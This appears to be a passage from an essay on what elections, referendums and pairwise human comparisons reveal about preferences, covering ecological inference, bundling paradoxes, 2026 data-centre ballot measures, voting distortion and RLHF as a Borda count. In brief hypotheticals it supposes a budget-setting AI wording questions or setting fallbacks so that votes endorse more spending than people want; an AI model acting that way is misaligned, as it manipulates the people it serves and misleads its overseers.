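Merlo and de Paula (2017) reach a much more hopeful conclusion about ordinary election results. In *Identification and Estimation of Preference Distributions When Voters Are Ideological*, they prove that vote totals alone can identify the whole distribution of preferences, including its spread. They call voters "ideological" if each has an ideal point in a space of policy positions and votes for the nearest candidate.

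If positions run along one dimension from 0 to 1 and two candidates stand at 0.2 and 0.6, every voter whose ideal point is below the midpoint of 0.4 votes for the candidate at 0.2. Her vote share is therefore the share of voters below 0.4. A contest between candidates at 0.5 and 0.9 gives the share below 0.7, and enough contests with different midpoints show the whole distribution of ideal points.

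In two dimensions, a straight line separates the supporters of two candidates, and a contest with more candidates divides the plane into polygons, one for each candidate. If candidates' positions vary enough between contests, the dividing lines cover every angle and location. The results then give the share of voters on each side of every line, and by a theorem of Cramér and Wold, those shares determine the distribution of voters.

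The same results also show how much voters care about each dimension. Suppose two different sets of weights, A and B, each with its own distribution of voters, fitted every possible result. One could then move both candidates so that the dividing line stayed in place under A but shifted under B. The vote shares could not change under A, so B could have no voters in the strip between the old line and the new one. Repeating the argument elsewhere would leave no voters anywhere in the plane, which is a contradiction.

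This is compatible with what Ge and colleagues prove, because their planes all pass through the centre of the sphere, whereas Merlo and de Paula's dividing lines can be anywhere. Suppose half the voters have an ideal point at −1 and the other half at 1. A line at 0 splits them 50–50, but it would also evenly split an electorate gathered closely around the centre. A line at 0.5 still splits the divided electorate in half, while the centrist voters all fall on one side of it. A graded question works for the same reason, since a threshold for strong preference moves the plane away from the centre.

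Besides assuming that voters are ideological, the proof requires the analyst to know where the candidates stand. Once she has accounted for measured characteristics of a place, such as income, candidates' positions must be unrelated to the preferences of the people who live there. Positions must also vary, and Merlo and de Paula note that the distribution of preferences would not be identifiable if every election had the same set of positions. In the budget country, all 20,000 precincts vote on the same two options. The returns show where each option's supporters live, but they divide voters along the same line in every precinct.

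Merlo and de Paula tested their method on the 1999 European Parliament elections in 693 precincts across ten countries. They placed the parties on two dimensions, left–right economic policy and European integration, using earlier estimates based on how members voted in the parliament elected that year. Three to seven party groups competed in each precinct. Their own estimates also accounted for the ratio of women to men, the share of residents over 35, income per head and unemployment.

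Voters appeared to give European integration less than a third of the weight of economic policy. Their ideal points formed several clusters, whereas many theories of politics assume a single peak. The correlation between predicted and actual vote shares was 0.84. It was 0.81 when Merlo and de Paula predicted the results in Portugal's 108 precincts from the other countries alone.

This is good evidence that the model can predict votes in a new place, but weaker evidence that the estimated preferences are right, because different distributions of preferences can predict similar vote shares. There were also fewer distinct questions than the 693 precincts, because some precincts shared a question. Portugal was a single constituency, so all 108 of its precincts chose among the same positions, and six of the other countries were also single constituencies.

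### From places to people

One of the European estimates did not match survey data. Precincts with more residents over 35 appeared slightly less right-leaning, but in a 1999 survey, people over 35 were a little more likely than younger people to place themselves on the right. The difference between precincts was well within the margin of error. Even a precise estimate would not have contradicted the survey, because younger people may vote differently in places where many older people live.

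Drawing conclusions about individuals from totals for places is called ecological inference. The system might try it after a referendum on fuel duty, to find out whether drivers oppose the increase. It knows how many drivers live in each precinct and how many people voted yes, but not how the drivers voted. Consider three precincts of 1,000 voters each:

| | Precinct A | Precinct B | Precinct C |
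|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, as a share of voters (known) | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Drivers who voted yes (hidden) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Non-drivers who voted yes (hidden) | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| All voters who voted yes (known) | 28% | 38% | 45% |

Support for the duty is higher in precincts with a larger share of drivers. A straight line through the known figures, extended to precincts with only drivers or none, suggests that 67% of drivers and 24% of non-drivers voted yes. The true figures are 10% and 49%. Perhaps people without cars want a higher duty most where traffic is heaviest. Treating a pattern among places as a pattern among people is called the ecological fallacy.

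Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, illustrate the problem with the 1968 US presidential election. In North Carolina, the segregationist George Wallace did better in counties with larger Black populations, even though hardly any Black voters supported him. In a survey of the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of Black respondents who had voted reported choosing Wallace. He did better in those counties because white voters supported him more heavily where more Black people lived.

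Each precinct gives one equation, in which total support is a weighted average of support in the two groups, but support in each group is unknown. Every additional precinct therefore adds one equation and two unknowns. One cautious response is the method of bounds, which *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) describes as finding the full range of individual patterns that fit the totals. In precinct A, non-drivers' support must lie between 20% and 31%, because nearly everyone there is a non-driver. In precinct C, drivers' support could be anywhere from zero to 90%.

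To get a single figure instead of a range, analysts must assume that a group's support does not depend on how common the group is locally, at least among otherwise similar places. The totals cannot show whether this is true. An earlier paper by the same pair, *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025), criticizes users of these methods for rarely asking whether their assumptions are plausible.

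Kuriwaki and McCartan tested several methods in cases where the true answer was known. In North Carolina, where the public voter file records both race and party registration, 74% of Black voters and about 20% of White voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 54 points. A standard method that used only precinct totals estimated the gap at 72 points. All the methods they tried overestimated the gap, though adding information on income, age, education and location reduced the error somewhat.

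They also used cast vote records, which keep each voter's choices together, to study people who vote for different parties for different offices. The records show that in part of one Wisconsin district, 16% of Joe Biden's voters chose the Republican candidate for Congress. A straight line fitted to the precinct totals put the share at 9%, and put the share of Donald Trump's voters who chose the Republican at an impossible 102%. In both tests, the estimates made voters look more divided into blocs than they were, so a system that relied on them would probably overstate conflict between groups.

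### How many votes, and who words them

Suppose citizens' preferences about budgets have ten independent dimensions. With nine or fewer differently worded votes, some direction is always at right angles to every question. Reversing every voter's preferences in that direction would change no result, so the results can't show even whether average support along it is positive or negative. Covering every direction therefore takes at least as many differently worded votes as there are dimensions.

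The minimum is not enough for accuracy, because a vote reports the share on each side of a plane and not the average support. In two dimensions, two votes at right angles can leave an error of up to 0.77 in the average type, which itself has a length of at most 1. Ten votes at evenly spaced angles reduce the maximum error to 0.16. In higher dimensions even spacing is harder to arrange, but one can calculate what happens if the questions are random, the whole electorate answers each one, and the system averages the results as in the proof above. These figures are for a unanimous electorate, the hardest case for this method:

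| Preference dimensions | Minimum number of votes | Votes for a typical error of 0.25 | Votes for a typical error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 23 | 150 |
| 10 | 10 | 220 | 1,400 |
| 100 | 100 | 2,500 | 16,000 |

Better-chosen questions or a better estimator could lower the figures in the last two columns, but a larger electorate could not, because the error comes entirely from directions that nobody asked about. At one vote every four years, covering ten dimensions would take at least 40 years, and reducing the error to 0.25 would take 220 questions, or almost nine centuries. With five propositions on each ballot paper, those 220 questions would need 44 polling days.

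The country could learn much faster by asking different people different questions. If 20 million citizens each answered one of 1,400 questions, every question would still get about 14,000 answers, enough to estimate the share of yes votes with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. A consultation or survey can work this way, but a binding vote can't, because citizens expect a say in every decision it settles.

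Ge and colleagues assume that whoever collects the answers can ask about any direction, and they call learning from a restricted set of questions an important open problem. The assistant's reviewers are restricted in this way because they can compare only the drafts the model writes. In politics, the people who choose the questions often have a stake in the answers. Governments word referendums, and parties take positions they hope will win. The parties' choices also cast doubt on Merlo and de Paula's assumption that positions are unrelated to local preferences.

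In the budget country, the system drafts the options itself. If it asked only about fuel duty, it would get 100% support from both the united and the divided electorate, and it would never detect the disagreement about schools. An independent body could prevent this by drawing questions at random. But a random direction in ten dimensions mixes all ten issues in arbitrary proportions, and few citizens would understand such a question on a ballot paper.

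## What a vote for a package says about its parts

An election also mixes many issues in one question, in proportions that the parties choose, and a voter has to take or leave the whole package. Winners often conclude that the public wants everything in their programme. A system that learned from elections could draw the same conclusion, which depends on three premises:

1. Most voters chose the winner.
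2. They chose it because they preferred its programme.
3. Anyone who prefers a programme also prefers each of its parts.

If all three conditions held, most voters would want every part. But some winners get less than half the vote, and people have many reasons for their choices. Even when most voters choose a party purely for its programme, few agree with all of it, and their small disagreements can add up to a majority against every item.

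### A winning programme with no popular parts

Around 1900, the Russian political scientist Moisei Ostrogorski complained that permanent parties force voters to accept unrelated policies together. A paradox named after him involves five voters and two parties, X and Y, which take opposite positions on three issues. Each voter supports the party she agrees with on more issues.

| | Fuel duty | School funding | Rent control | Votes for |
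|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | X | X | Y | X |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| Voter 3 | Y | X | X | X |
| Voter 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Voter 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Majority | Y, 3–2 | Y, 3–2 | Y, 3–2 | X, 3–2 |

Party X wins the election 3–2, although voters prefer party Y's position 3–2 on every issue. Nobody has made a mistake or voted tactically. Each of X's supporters disagrees with it about something, while Y's supporters agree with it about everything, and the election result doesn't show this difference.

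A landslide doesn't rule out the paradox. Each of the winner's voters must agree with more than half of its programme, so average support for its positions must be more than half its share of the vote. That average could be as low as 26% for a party with 51% of the vote, and as low as 41% for a party with 80%.

These are worst cases. For a more typical one, suppose the public leans slightly one way or the other on each of k equally important issues. The leanings follow a normal distribution and are unrelated, and a voter's view on one issue does not predict her views on the others. In a large electorate, the chance that the majority shares the winner's position on any given issue is then

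½ + arcsin(1/√k)/π

With three issues, the chance is 70%, and knowing who won gives 0.11 bits of information about each issue. With 99 issues, the chance is 53% and the information falls to 0.003 bits. The budget system's programme has hundreds of figures and clauses, so under these assumptions its victory would provide almost no information about any one of them. Real opinions cluster, which makes an election more informative. If each person's views all followed from their position between left and right, the majority's view on one issue would be strong evidence of its views on the others.

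Deciding each issue separately can leave a majority of voters on the losing side most of the time, as the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in 1976. If the five voters held three referendums, Y's position would win all of them, but voters 1, 2 and 3 would each lose two out of three. This cannot happen if the winning side averages at least three-quarters of the vote. If more than half the voters lost on more than half the issues, over a quarter of all votes would be on the losing side.

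### The presidential mandate

American presidents often claim a mandate from voters to carry out their policies. Dahl (1988), in *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency*, traces the claim to Andrew Jackson, who vetoed a new charter for the national bank in 1832 and won re-election that year with the bank as the main issue. Dahl accepts that an election gives the winner legal authority and shows which candidate the largest group of voters put first. He disputes that most voters chose the winner because of his policies and want him to pursue them.

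In 1980, the incoming vice-president called Ronald Reagan's victory a mandate for peace, prosperity and much else. Reagan had won 50.9% of the vote, and many of his supporters cared more about voting against Jimmy Carter, the sitting president, than about voting for Reagan. On the same day, Democrats won just over half the votes for the House of Representatives. Dahl takes much of his evidence from Stanley Kelley's *Interpreting Elections* (1983), which also examined the landslides of Lyndon Johnson in 1964 and Richard Nixon in 1972. No more than 21% of survey respondents named any one major policy of Johnson's or Nixon's as a reason to like him or his party.

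The 50.9% is the weaker part of this case, because a larger share would have met one condition for a mandate without showing why people voted as they did. The 21% is better evidence about reasons, though people can support a policy without mentioning it when an interviewer asks what they like about a candidate. Kelley found that large majorities of the voters who cared about certain issues supported the winners' policies on them.

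Kelley's solution was to let elections choose the president and let surveys explain the choice. Dahl replies that a careful analysis may still not support the president's claim, and that it usually arrives too late to restrain him. The first full survey study of a presidential election covered the 1940 race and came out in 1944. A system with good surveys would not face the same delay, but it would be learning about policies from the surveys rather than from the vote.

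More recently, researchers have studied why politicians act on mandates that scholars doubt. Patricia Conley argued in 2001 that a mandate is an inference politicians make about each other and about future voters. In her view, presidents claim one when they expect Congress to go along, either because it already agrees with them or because its members fear that voters would side with the president. She found that presidents were more likely to claim a mandate after a landslide and when they expected little opposition.

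Grossback, Peterson and Stimson (2005), in *Comparing Competing Theories on the Causes of Mandate Perceptions*, tested this account against another, in which members of Congress infer for themselves from the election results that public opinion has moved. They classified votes in Congress since 1960 as liberal or conservative and worked out each member's usual mix. They then counted the members whose votes early in a new session shifted from that mix toward the winning party by more than one standard deviation. Members responded more to signs that public preferences were changing than to a president's declaration.

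Politicians took three elections for mandates, those of 1964, 1980 and 1994. In an earlier paper with Amy Gangl, the same three political scientists found that members of Congress changed how they voted after these elections, then returned to their usual positions as time passed and new information arrived. The shift is good evidence that politicians thought voters had sent a message, but it does not show that voters had sent one, and the four were sceptical that they had.

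Surprise seems to have mattered more than the size of the victory. Grossback and colleagues point out that everyone knew Nixon was popular before his 1972 landslide, so the result gave members of Congress little reason to change their minds. Reagan won by a landslide in 1984 although the electorate had moved to the left during his first term. A system that treated his margin as a measure of support for conservative policies would have adjusted in the wrong direction.

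### Taking the package apart

Referendums can separate issues that elections combine. In *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives* (2008), the economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate explain why this might matter even when parties compete hard for votes. Each citizen casts one vote for a candidate who has positions on many issues, so a party can safely take an unpopular position on an issue that decides few votes. Citizens' initiatives let people put a law on the ballot by collecting signatures, so voters can decide that issue separately.

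Suppose 70 of 100 voters want a stricter gun law and 30 do not. Ten of the opponents vote on guns alone. The other 90 voters vote on public spending alone, and they split 45–45. If one party backs the gun law and the other opposes it, the first loses 55–45. Both parties therefore oppose the law, and no election result can show that 70% of voters want it. A ballot initiative on the gun law alone would pass 70–30.

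The evidence for this effect is mixed. Besley and Coate (2003) found that electricity prices were lower in US states where voters elected utility regulators than in states where politicians appointed them. Electing regulators lets voters judge electricity prices separately from everything else a governor does. John Matsusaka (2010) compared laws with public opinion on ten issues in all 50 states. Laws matched the majority's view 59% of the time overall, and the rate was about 18 percentage points higher in states that allowed initiatives than in states that did not. But states did not adopt initiatives at random, so the difference may have other causes. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012) studied 39 policies and found that laws matched majority opinion only about half the time, and that initiatives were not among the factors that made the most difference.

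### What separate questions leave out

Asking about issues one at a time works best when a voter's opinion on one does not depend on the outcome of the others. *The Paradox of Multiple Elections* (Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and William Zwicker, 1998) gives an example with 13 voters and three propositions. Suppose each proposition is a different tax, and the schools will close unless at least one passes. One voter supports all three taxes, three support two (one voter for each possible pair), and nine support only one (three voters for each tax). Each tax loses by seven votes to six, so the schools close, although no voter rejected all three taxes.

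The budget system would learn from the totals that most people voted against each tax, but not that everyone was willing to pay at least one. Publishing the combination of answers on each ballot would show that nobody chose the outcome, though it wouldn't show which voters would have accepted a second tax if their favourite failed. Brams and his colleagues suggest letting people vote on whole combinations, but ten yes/no propositions allow 1,024 of them.

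They also found a real case in California in 1990, where no voter in their data was on the winning side of all 28 propositions. If every proposition had been decided 60–40 and voters' answers had been unrelated, only about one ballot in 1.6 million would have matched all 28 results. The case therefore doesn't show that the propositions were linked, or that voters disliked the outcome.

Whoever writes a referendum question also affects what the answer means. In a model by Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal (1978), an official proposes a budget and voters can only accept it or fall back on a fixed alternative. Suppose the middle voter wants to spend 100 million on schools, and a no vote would cut spending to 60 million. If she dislikes overspending and underspending equally, she will accept any budget between 60 million and 140 million. An official who wants a large budget can propose 139 million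 and win. The result shows only that most voters prefer 139 million to 60 million. A budget system that drafted the proposal and set the fallback could win a majority for far more spending than most people wanted.

Some options also cover many possible futures. In the United Kingdom's June 2016 referendum, 51.9% of voters voted to leave the European Union. The ballot gave them no way to indicate whether the country should stay in the single market or the customs union, or leave without an agreement. If about one Leave voter in 27 preferred staying in the EU to a particular form of leaving, and no Remain voter preferred that form to staying, then that form lacked majority support. In spring 2019, the House of Commons held two rounds of votes on alternative plans, and none won a majority. A customs union came closest, losing by three votes.

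### Data centres in the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 prompted many claims about what voters think of AI. Democrats won both chambers of Congress after a campaign full of opposition to data centres, the large facilities that run AI. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reported that spending on television advertisements mentioning data centres exceeded $380 million. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argued that voters' anger had helped Democrats win, and *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) called hatred of data centres the clearest lesson of the result.

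The election results for Congress and governorships cannot establish either claim. Of the 34 winning governors, 32 supported tighter rules, but that count leaves out the losers, who may also have supported tighter rules. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley first opposed a moratorium on new data centres, then backed one under pressure from his Republican opponent. If both candidates promise restrictions, the choice between them does not show whether voters want restrictions.

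*How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) cites a *Newsweek* analysis which found that the lawmakers most in favour of faster data center construction were the most likely to lose their seats. These losses may not reflect voters' views on construction. President Trump was the industry's best-known champion, and his party did badly across the country. If most of these lawmakers were Republicans, they would probably have lost more often than others anyway.

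Exit polls get closer to voters' reasons, but the answers depend heavily on the question. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites a pre-election NBC poll in which only 3% of voters named AI data centres as the country's most important issue. In exit polls, a majority of voters called data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Both findings can be right because voters can consider an issue major without ranking it first.

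Other surveys suggest other causes. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four voters in ten put the economy first and about three in ten the state of democracy. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026), a progressive polling project's survey of 3,000 midterm voters, found that 60% placed inflation and the cost of living among their top five issues. When asked what message they wanted to send, 27% called for change and 24% expressed opposition to Trump. Concern about the cost of living overlaps with concern about data centres, since the main worry about data centres, according to Reason, is that they raise electricity prices.

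The figures in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) are evidence against reading a vote for a party as a vote for each of its positions. Most people who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed one and still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Ohio's new Democratic senator, Sherrod Brown, had called his opponent "the face of data centers", and he won among people who opposed them. But the CBS News exit poll (2026) found that he also won among younger voters, independents and people who rated the economy badly, so his victory can't show how much the issue of data centres contributed to it.

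Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not, and suggests that the issue no longer set them apart because Republicans had turned against data centres too. Democrats in difficult races may also have used the issue more. Measuring the issue's effect on votes would require knowing how the same people would have voted without it, which neither the returns nor the exit polls record.

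Voters decided on data centres directly in local ballot measures, and they almost always opposed them. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 41 measures and found that voters took the restrictive side in all but one. The VW Independent's *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026) gives a later national count of 47, with 44 results against data centres, one in favour and two undecided. In Ohio, nearly 77% of voters in Upper Sandusky approved a ban. Voters in Piqua, in the same state, approved a ban by two to one and removed three city commissioners who had approved a data centre for Meta. Taken alone, the removals could have had many causes, but the vote for a ban on the same ballot makes the reason fairly plain.

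*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) therefore rests on stronger evidence than commentary that relied on the congressional results. The places that voted were not a random sample, since many measures began as petitions by local opponents, but selection is unlikely to explain all of the opposition. In Wilmington, Ohio, city leaders asked voters to rezone land for data centres, and about 80% refused. The CBS News exit polls also found large national majorities against having a data centre nearby.

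The measures still differed. Some banned data centres outright, and others banned only those using more than 25 megawatts of power. In the Ohio village of Perry, 87% of voters backed a rule that data centres receiving tax incentives must take out a bond to guarantee the local tax revenue they promise. Someone who wanted a data centre could vote for that rule to make sure it paid the promised tax. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota (population 940), where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial developments in general.

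None of these votes measured support for AI itself. Angela Huffman, who helped organize the petition in Upper Sandusky, told a reporter that she did not oppose AI or development generally. She objected to tax breaks for developers and to the lack of local protections and consultation. The 77% vote for the ban does not measure how many of her neighbours shared her position and how many wanted less AI altogether.

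## Strength of preference and disagreement among voters

Even a separate vote on every issue would not show how much people care. Suppose 100 voters choose between budgets A and B. For 51 of them, A has a utility of 0.51 and B a utility of 0.50, so they are almost indifferent. For the other 49, A has a utility of 0 and B a utility of 0.9. A wins 51–49, but its total utility is 26.0, while B's is 69.6, about 2.7 times as high. The ballots would look the same if the 51 cared deeply and the 49 hardly at all, so the budget system cannot detect from the result that it is carrying out the worse budget.

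The ratio of 2.7 measures the loss in one case. A voting rule's distortion is the largest such ratio any case can produce. Without some limit on utilities, the worst case is infinite, because the winner's supporters might get almost nothing from either option. Researchers therefore often assume that each voter's utilities add up to 1. Under that assumption, *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives the worst case for an evenly split vote, in which A's supporters value both options at ½, B's supporters value B at 1 and A at 0, and B's total utility is three times A's.

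More generally, if the winner of a two-way vote gets a share p, the other option can be at most 2/p − 1 times as good. This limit is 2.9 for a share of 51%, 2.3 for 60% and 1.5 for 80%. A larger majority therefore puts a tighter limit on how bad the result can be, even though the ballots don't record how strongly anyone feels.

### Adding up utilities

These calculations add up different people's utilities, and it is contestable whether that is meaningful. A voter's ballots show how she orders the options, but not how her units of utility compare with anyone else's. Making each voter's utilities sum to 1, which Mandal and colleagues compare to the principle of "one voter, one vote", is a fairness convention. It doesn't measure how much the outcome matters to each voter, so someone whose livelihood depends on the budget gets the same total as someone who will barely notice it.

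The main argument for adding up individual utilities comes from a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites it in support of average utility as a goal. If individuals and society both judge risky prospects by expected utility, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not set the weights, so somebody still has to decide how much one person's unit of utility counts against another's.

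A total also ignores how utility is distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but multiplying the utilities instead of adding them would favour the first answer.

In the opening example, the choice of scale makes little difference. B is better unless a unit of utility counts at least 86 times as much for a member of the majority as for a member of the minority. This won't persuade someone who considers all comparisons of utility between people meaningless. But counting ballots doesn't avoid the problem, since it gives a weak preference the same weight as a strong one.

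### What a few bits about strength can do

The worst case gets worse as the number of options grows. Suppose 100 voters choose among five budgets, and A gets 22 votes, B gets 21, and C, D and E get 19 each. A's supporters hardly care which budget wins and value each at 0.2. B's supporters value B at 1 and the rest at 0. The other 57 voters value their own favourite at just over 0.5 and B at just under 0.5. A wins with a total utility of 4.4, although B's total is about 54, or 12 times as much.

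With m options, the winner gets at least 1/m of the votes. Each of its supporters values it at 1/m or more, because a favourite can't be worth less than the average option. The winner's average utility is therefore at least 1/m². No option can average more than 1, so the distortion is at most m², or 25 with five options. Mandal and colleagues prove that no other method using log₂ m bits per voter lowers this order of growth, unless it involves chance.

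Full rankings don't lower it either. In the example, the supporters of C, D and E would all rank B second whether they valued B nearly as much as their first choice or not at all.

Mandal and colleagues instead ask voters for a rough value. The table shows how many bits this takes with 16 options and how fast distortion grows with the number of options, m.

| What each voter reports | Bits per voter with 16 options | Distortion grows in proportion to |
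|---|---|---|
| Her favourite | 4 | m² |
| A full ranking | 44 | m² |
| Her favourite, and whether its value is above or below ¼ | 5 | m√m |
| Her favourite, and its value to within a factor of two | 6 | m |
| A rough value for every option | 37 | nothing (it stays constant) |

With five options, the dividing line for the one extra bit about strength is about 0.45. The rule counts each vote at the top of its range, which is 0.45 for A's lukewarm supporters and 1 for everyone else. B therefore wins by 21 to 9.8, a result that 40 bits about order do not produce.

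This works only if voters can put numbers on their preferences and report them honestly. A's supporters could keep A in first place by claiming to value it above 0.45. Kempe (2019), in *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting*, accepts that software agents might calculate their utilities in an economic setting, but considers this much less realistic for people choosing between politicians.

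### When preferences follow from positions

The m² figure applies when each voter's utilities can follow any pattern. Distortion is much lower if voters and options have positions in some space, such as a political spectrum, and a voter's distance from an option measures how bad it is for her. The aim is then to minimize the total distance between the voters and the chosen option.

Suppose A and B are two units apart, with half the voters midway between them and the other half at B. If A wins the tie, voters are on average 1.5 units from the winner, compared with 0.5 if B wins, so the ratio is 3. No tied vote can produce a higher ratio. Anyone who votes for A must be at least one unit from B, so the average distance to B can't be very small, and nobody can be more than two units farther from A than from B. These limits rule out the cases that cause high distortion elsewhere, in which the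 winner's supporters have almost nothing at stake.

With many options, some rules that use full rankings keep distortion at 3, and no rule without chance does better. Ballots that name only one option lose this advantage. Kempe proves that their distortion is at least 2m − 1, or 199 with 100 candidates. For ballots of b bits of any other design, his lower bound is

(2m − 4)/b − 1

Naming one of 100 candidates takes seven bits, and every seven-bit ballot has a distortion of at least 27. A ballot would need at least 49 bits to reduce the distortion to 3.

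If officials picked one voter at random and elected that voter's favourite candidate, the expected distortion would be below 3, even though they had asked only one person. Kempe observes that most organizations are wary of making important decisions this way.

His bound also assumes that everyone answers once, using the same code. *Tree Plurality Veto* (Chen, Cheng and Wang, 2026) studies voting in several rounds. In an existing method, Plurality Veto, each candidate starts with one point for every voter who ranks them first. Voters then take turns removing a point from the candidate they like least among those with points left, and the last candidate to run out wins. This keeps distortion at 3 with only a favourite and a veto from each voter, but taking turns is impractical with 20 million voters. The new method groups voters by favourite and runs small contests in parallel, which guarantees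 a distortion of at most 2r − 1 in r rounds.

Chen and colleagues also prove that n voters must send at least 2n/(α + 1) bits in total to guarantee a distortion of at most α, where α is 3 or more, even with two candidates and unlimited rounds. For 20 million voters and a distortion of 3, that is 10 million bits. The bound holds because everyone whose answer did not affect the messages might strongly prefer the loser, while everyone else is nearly indifferent.

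The 10 million bits measure the information voters send. The national total officials publish takes 24 bits, which is still enough to identify the majority's choice. The bound also assumes a method that doesn't use randomness, so it doesn't apply to random sampling.

### Comparisons lose strength too

Dense feedback seems better than ballots at showing how strongly people prefer something, because people who hardly care choose less consistently. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the difference in utility multiplied by a factor β. This β describes how consistently people choose and is unrelated to the β that sets the strength of optimization in RLHF. At β = 5, a user picks the better of two drafts 99.3% of the time if their utilities differ by 1, and 62%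 of the time if they differ by 0.1. If the 100 voters in the opening example chose this way, the 51 who were nearly indifferent would split almost evenly, and B would win by 73% to 27%.

Inconsistency reveals strength only up to a point, because the curve flattens. When two drafts are almost equally good, the chance of choosing the better one rises by 1.25 per unit of utility at β = 5. Over the whole range from 0 to 1, it rises by an average of only 0.49 per unit. A weak preference can therefore shift the result about 2.5 times as much, for each unit of utility, as a strong one. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below this same ratio when there are many drafts:

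(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

It equals 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5.0 at β = 10, and holds even with unlimited users.

The proof constructs a population in which pairwise votes cannot reveal the best draft. At β = 5, suppose 20% of users value draft a at 1 and every other draft at 0. The remaining 80% value a at 0 and every other draft at 0.1. The first group chooses a over a rival 99.3% of the time and the second group does so 38% of the time, so a wins half its comparisons. The rivals also split 50–50 against each other, since everyone is indifferent between them. Yet a's average utility is about 2.5 times that of any rival.

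Two comparisons from the same user could reveal draft a. If users chose independently each time, 31% would pick it over two different rivals, while any other draft would win both of its comparisons with 25% of users. A method that kept each user's answers together could use this difference, but standard methods do not. Gölz and colleagues show that the bound still applies to any method that rarely selects an option that would lose a majority vote against every other option.

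The bound does not grow with the number of drafts, so comparisons do much better than the ballots with a distortion of m². Gölz and colleagues suggest β ≈ 4.6, assuming people pick the worst possible draft over the best 1% of the time. They consider the resulting bound of 2.34 quite reasonable for a worst case.

If utilities have no upper limit, neither does the loss. Aouad and colleagues describe a population in which 70% of users prefer one option by 1 unit and 30% strongly prefer the other. With ordinary Bradley–Terry choices, the first option wins about 51% of comparisons whether the minority's preference is 10 units or 1,000. Standard RLHF scores the first option higher in both cases, although the second is better by 2.3 units on average even when the minority's preference is only 10 units.

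Aouad and colleagues propose a different way of fitting the reward model, using only which draft wins more often and ignoring the margin. If individual utilities vary symmetrically around the average, the majority always prefers the draft with the higher average utility, so this method recovers the right order. In a test on simulated users modelled on real people, its rankings differed from the population's average preferences on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for standard RLHF. It would still fail in the 70–30 population, where utilities are not symmetric and the majority prefers the worse option.

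### RLHF as a Borda count

Standard RLHF also loses information that the comparisons contain. In the 18th century, Jean-Charles de Borda proposed that voters rank the options and give each one a point for every option ranked below it. The equivalent for comparisons is an answer's win rate, the share of comparisons it would win against randomly drawn alternatives. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers exactly by win rate. At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking by score and ranking by win rate give the same order.

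Suppose 100 reviewers rank three drafts, x, y and z, and always choose accordingly:

| Reviewers | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | x | y | z |
| 35 | y | z | x |
| 25 | z | x | y |

Reviewers prefer draft x to y by 65–35, y to z by 75–25, and z to x by 60–40. If every pair is compared equally often, the average win rates are 52.5% for x, 55% for y and 42.5% for z. RLHF gives y the highest score, although 65% of reviewers prefer x to y.

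The winner also depends on which other drafts are in the data. If the developers add a near-copy of y, and reviewers split evenly between the two versions, x's average rises to 56.7% and y's falls to 53.3%. Now x scores highest, though nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models constantly produce paraphrases, and describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours.

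Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use scores. It trains a model to produce a mix of answers that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other mix. For a fixed set of options, this is the same as an older voting rule, maximal lotteries. In the example, the mix is 50% x, 20% y and 30% z. Against x, what the mix loses by sometimes producing y equals what it gains by sometimes producing z, and its gains and losses also balance against the other two drafts.

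Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion for single comparisons, 2.5 at β = 5. The mix of answers it produces at least ties with the best answer in a direct comparison, so the flattening of the curve can introduce error only once. RLHF compares answers by how each fares against other answers, so the error can enter twice. The same results put RLHF's distortion between 3.5 and 6.4 at β = 5, even before the penalty for drifting from the original model.

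That penalty can make matters far worse. Suppose nearly all the comparisons involve a draft c that the original model almost never writes, so the real choice is between a and b. Most users love c, value a slightly and value b at 0, while a small minority values only b. Because most users choose c over both a and b, their comparisons barely reveal that they prefer a to b, while the minority's comparisons clearly reveal its preference for b. RLHF then favours b. In Gölz and colleagues' version of this example, a is about three times as good as b at β = 5 and about 220 times as good at β = 10. Nash learning keeps its guarantee because it compares a and b directly.

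Randomly varying the assistant's answers is easy because language models already do it, but a system that set the national budget at random would probably be harder to justify.

### When there is no collective ranking to learn

The three drafts form a Condorcet cycle, in which majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x even though each reviewer's own ranking is consistent. No reward model can reproduce these majorities, because x would have to score higher than y, y higher than z, and z higher than x.

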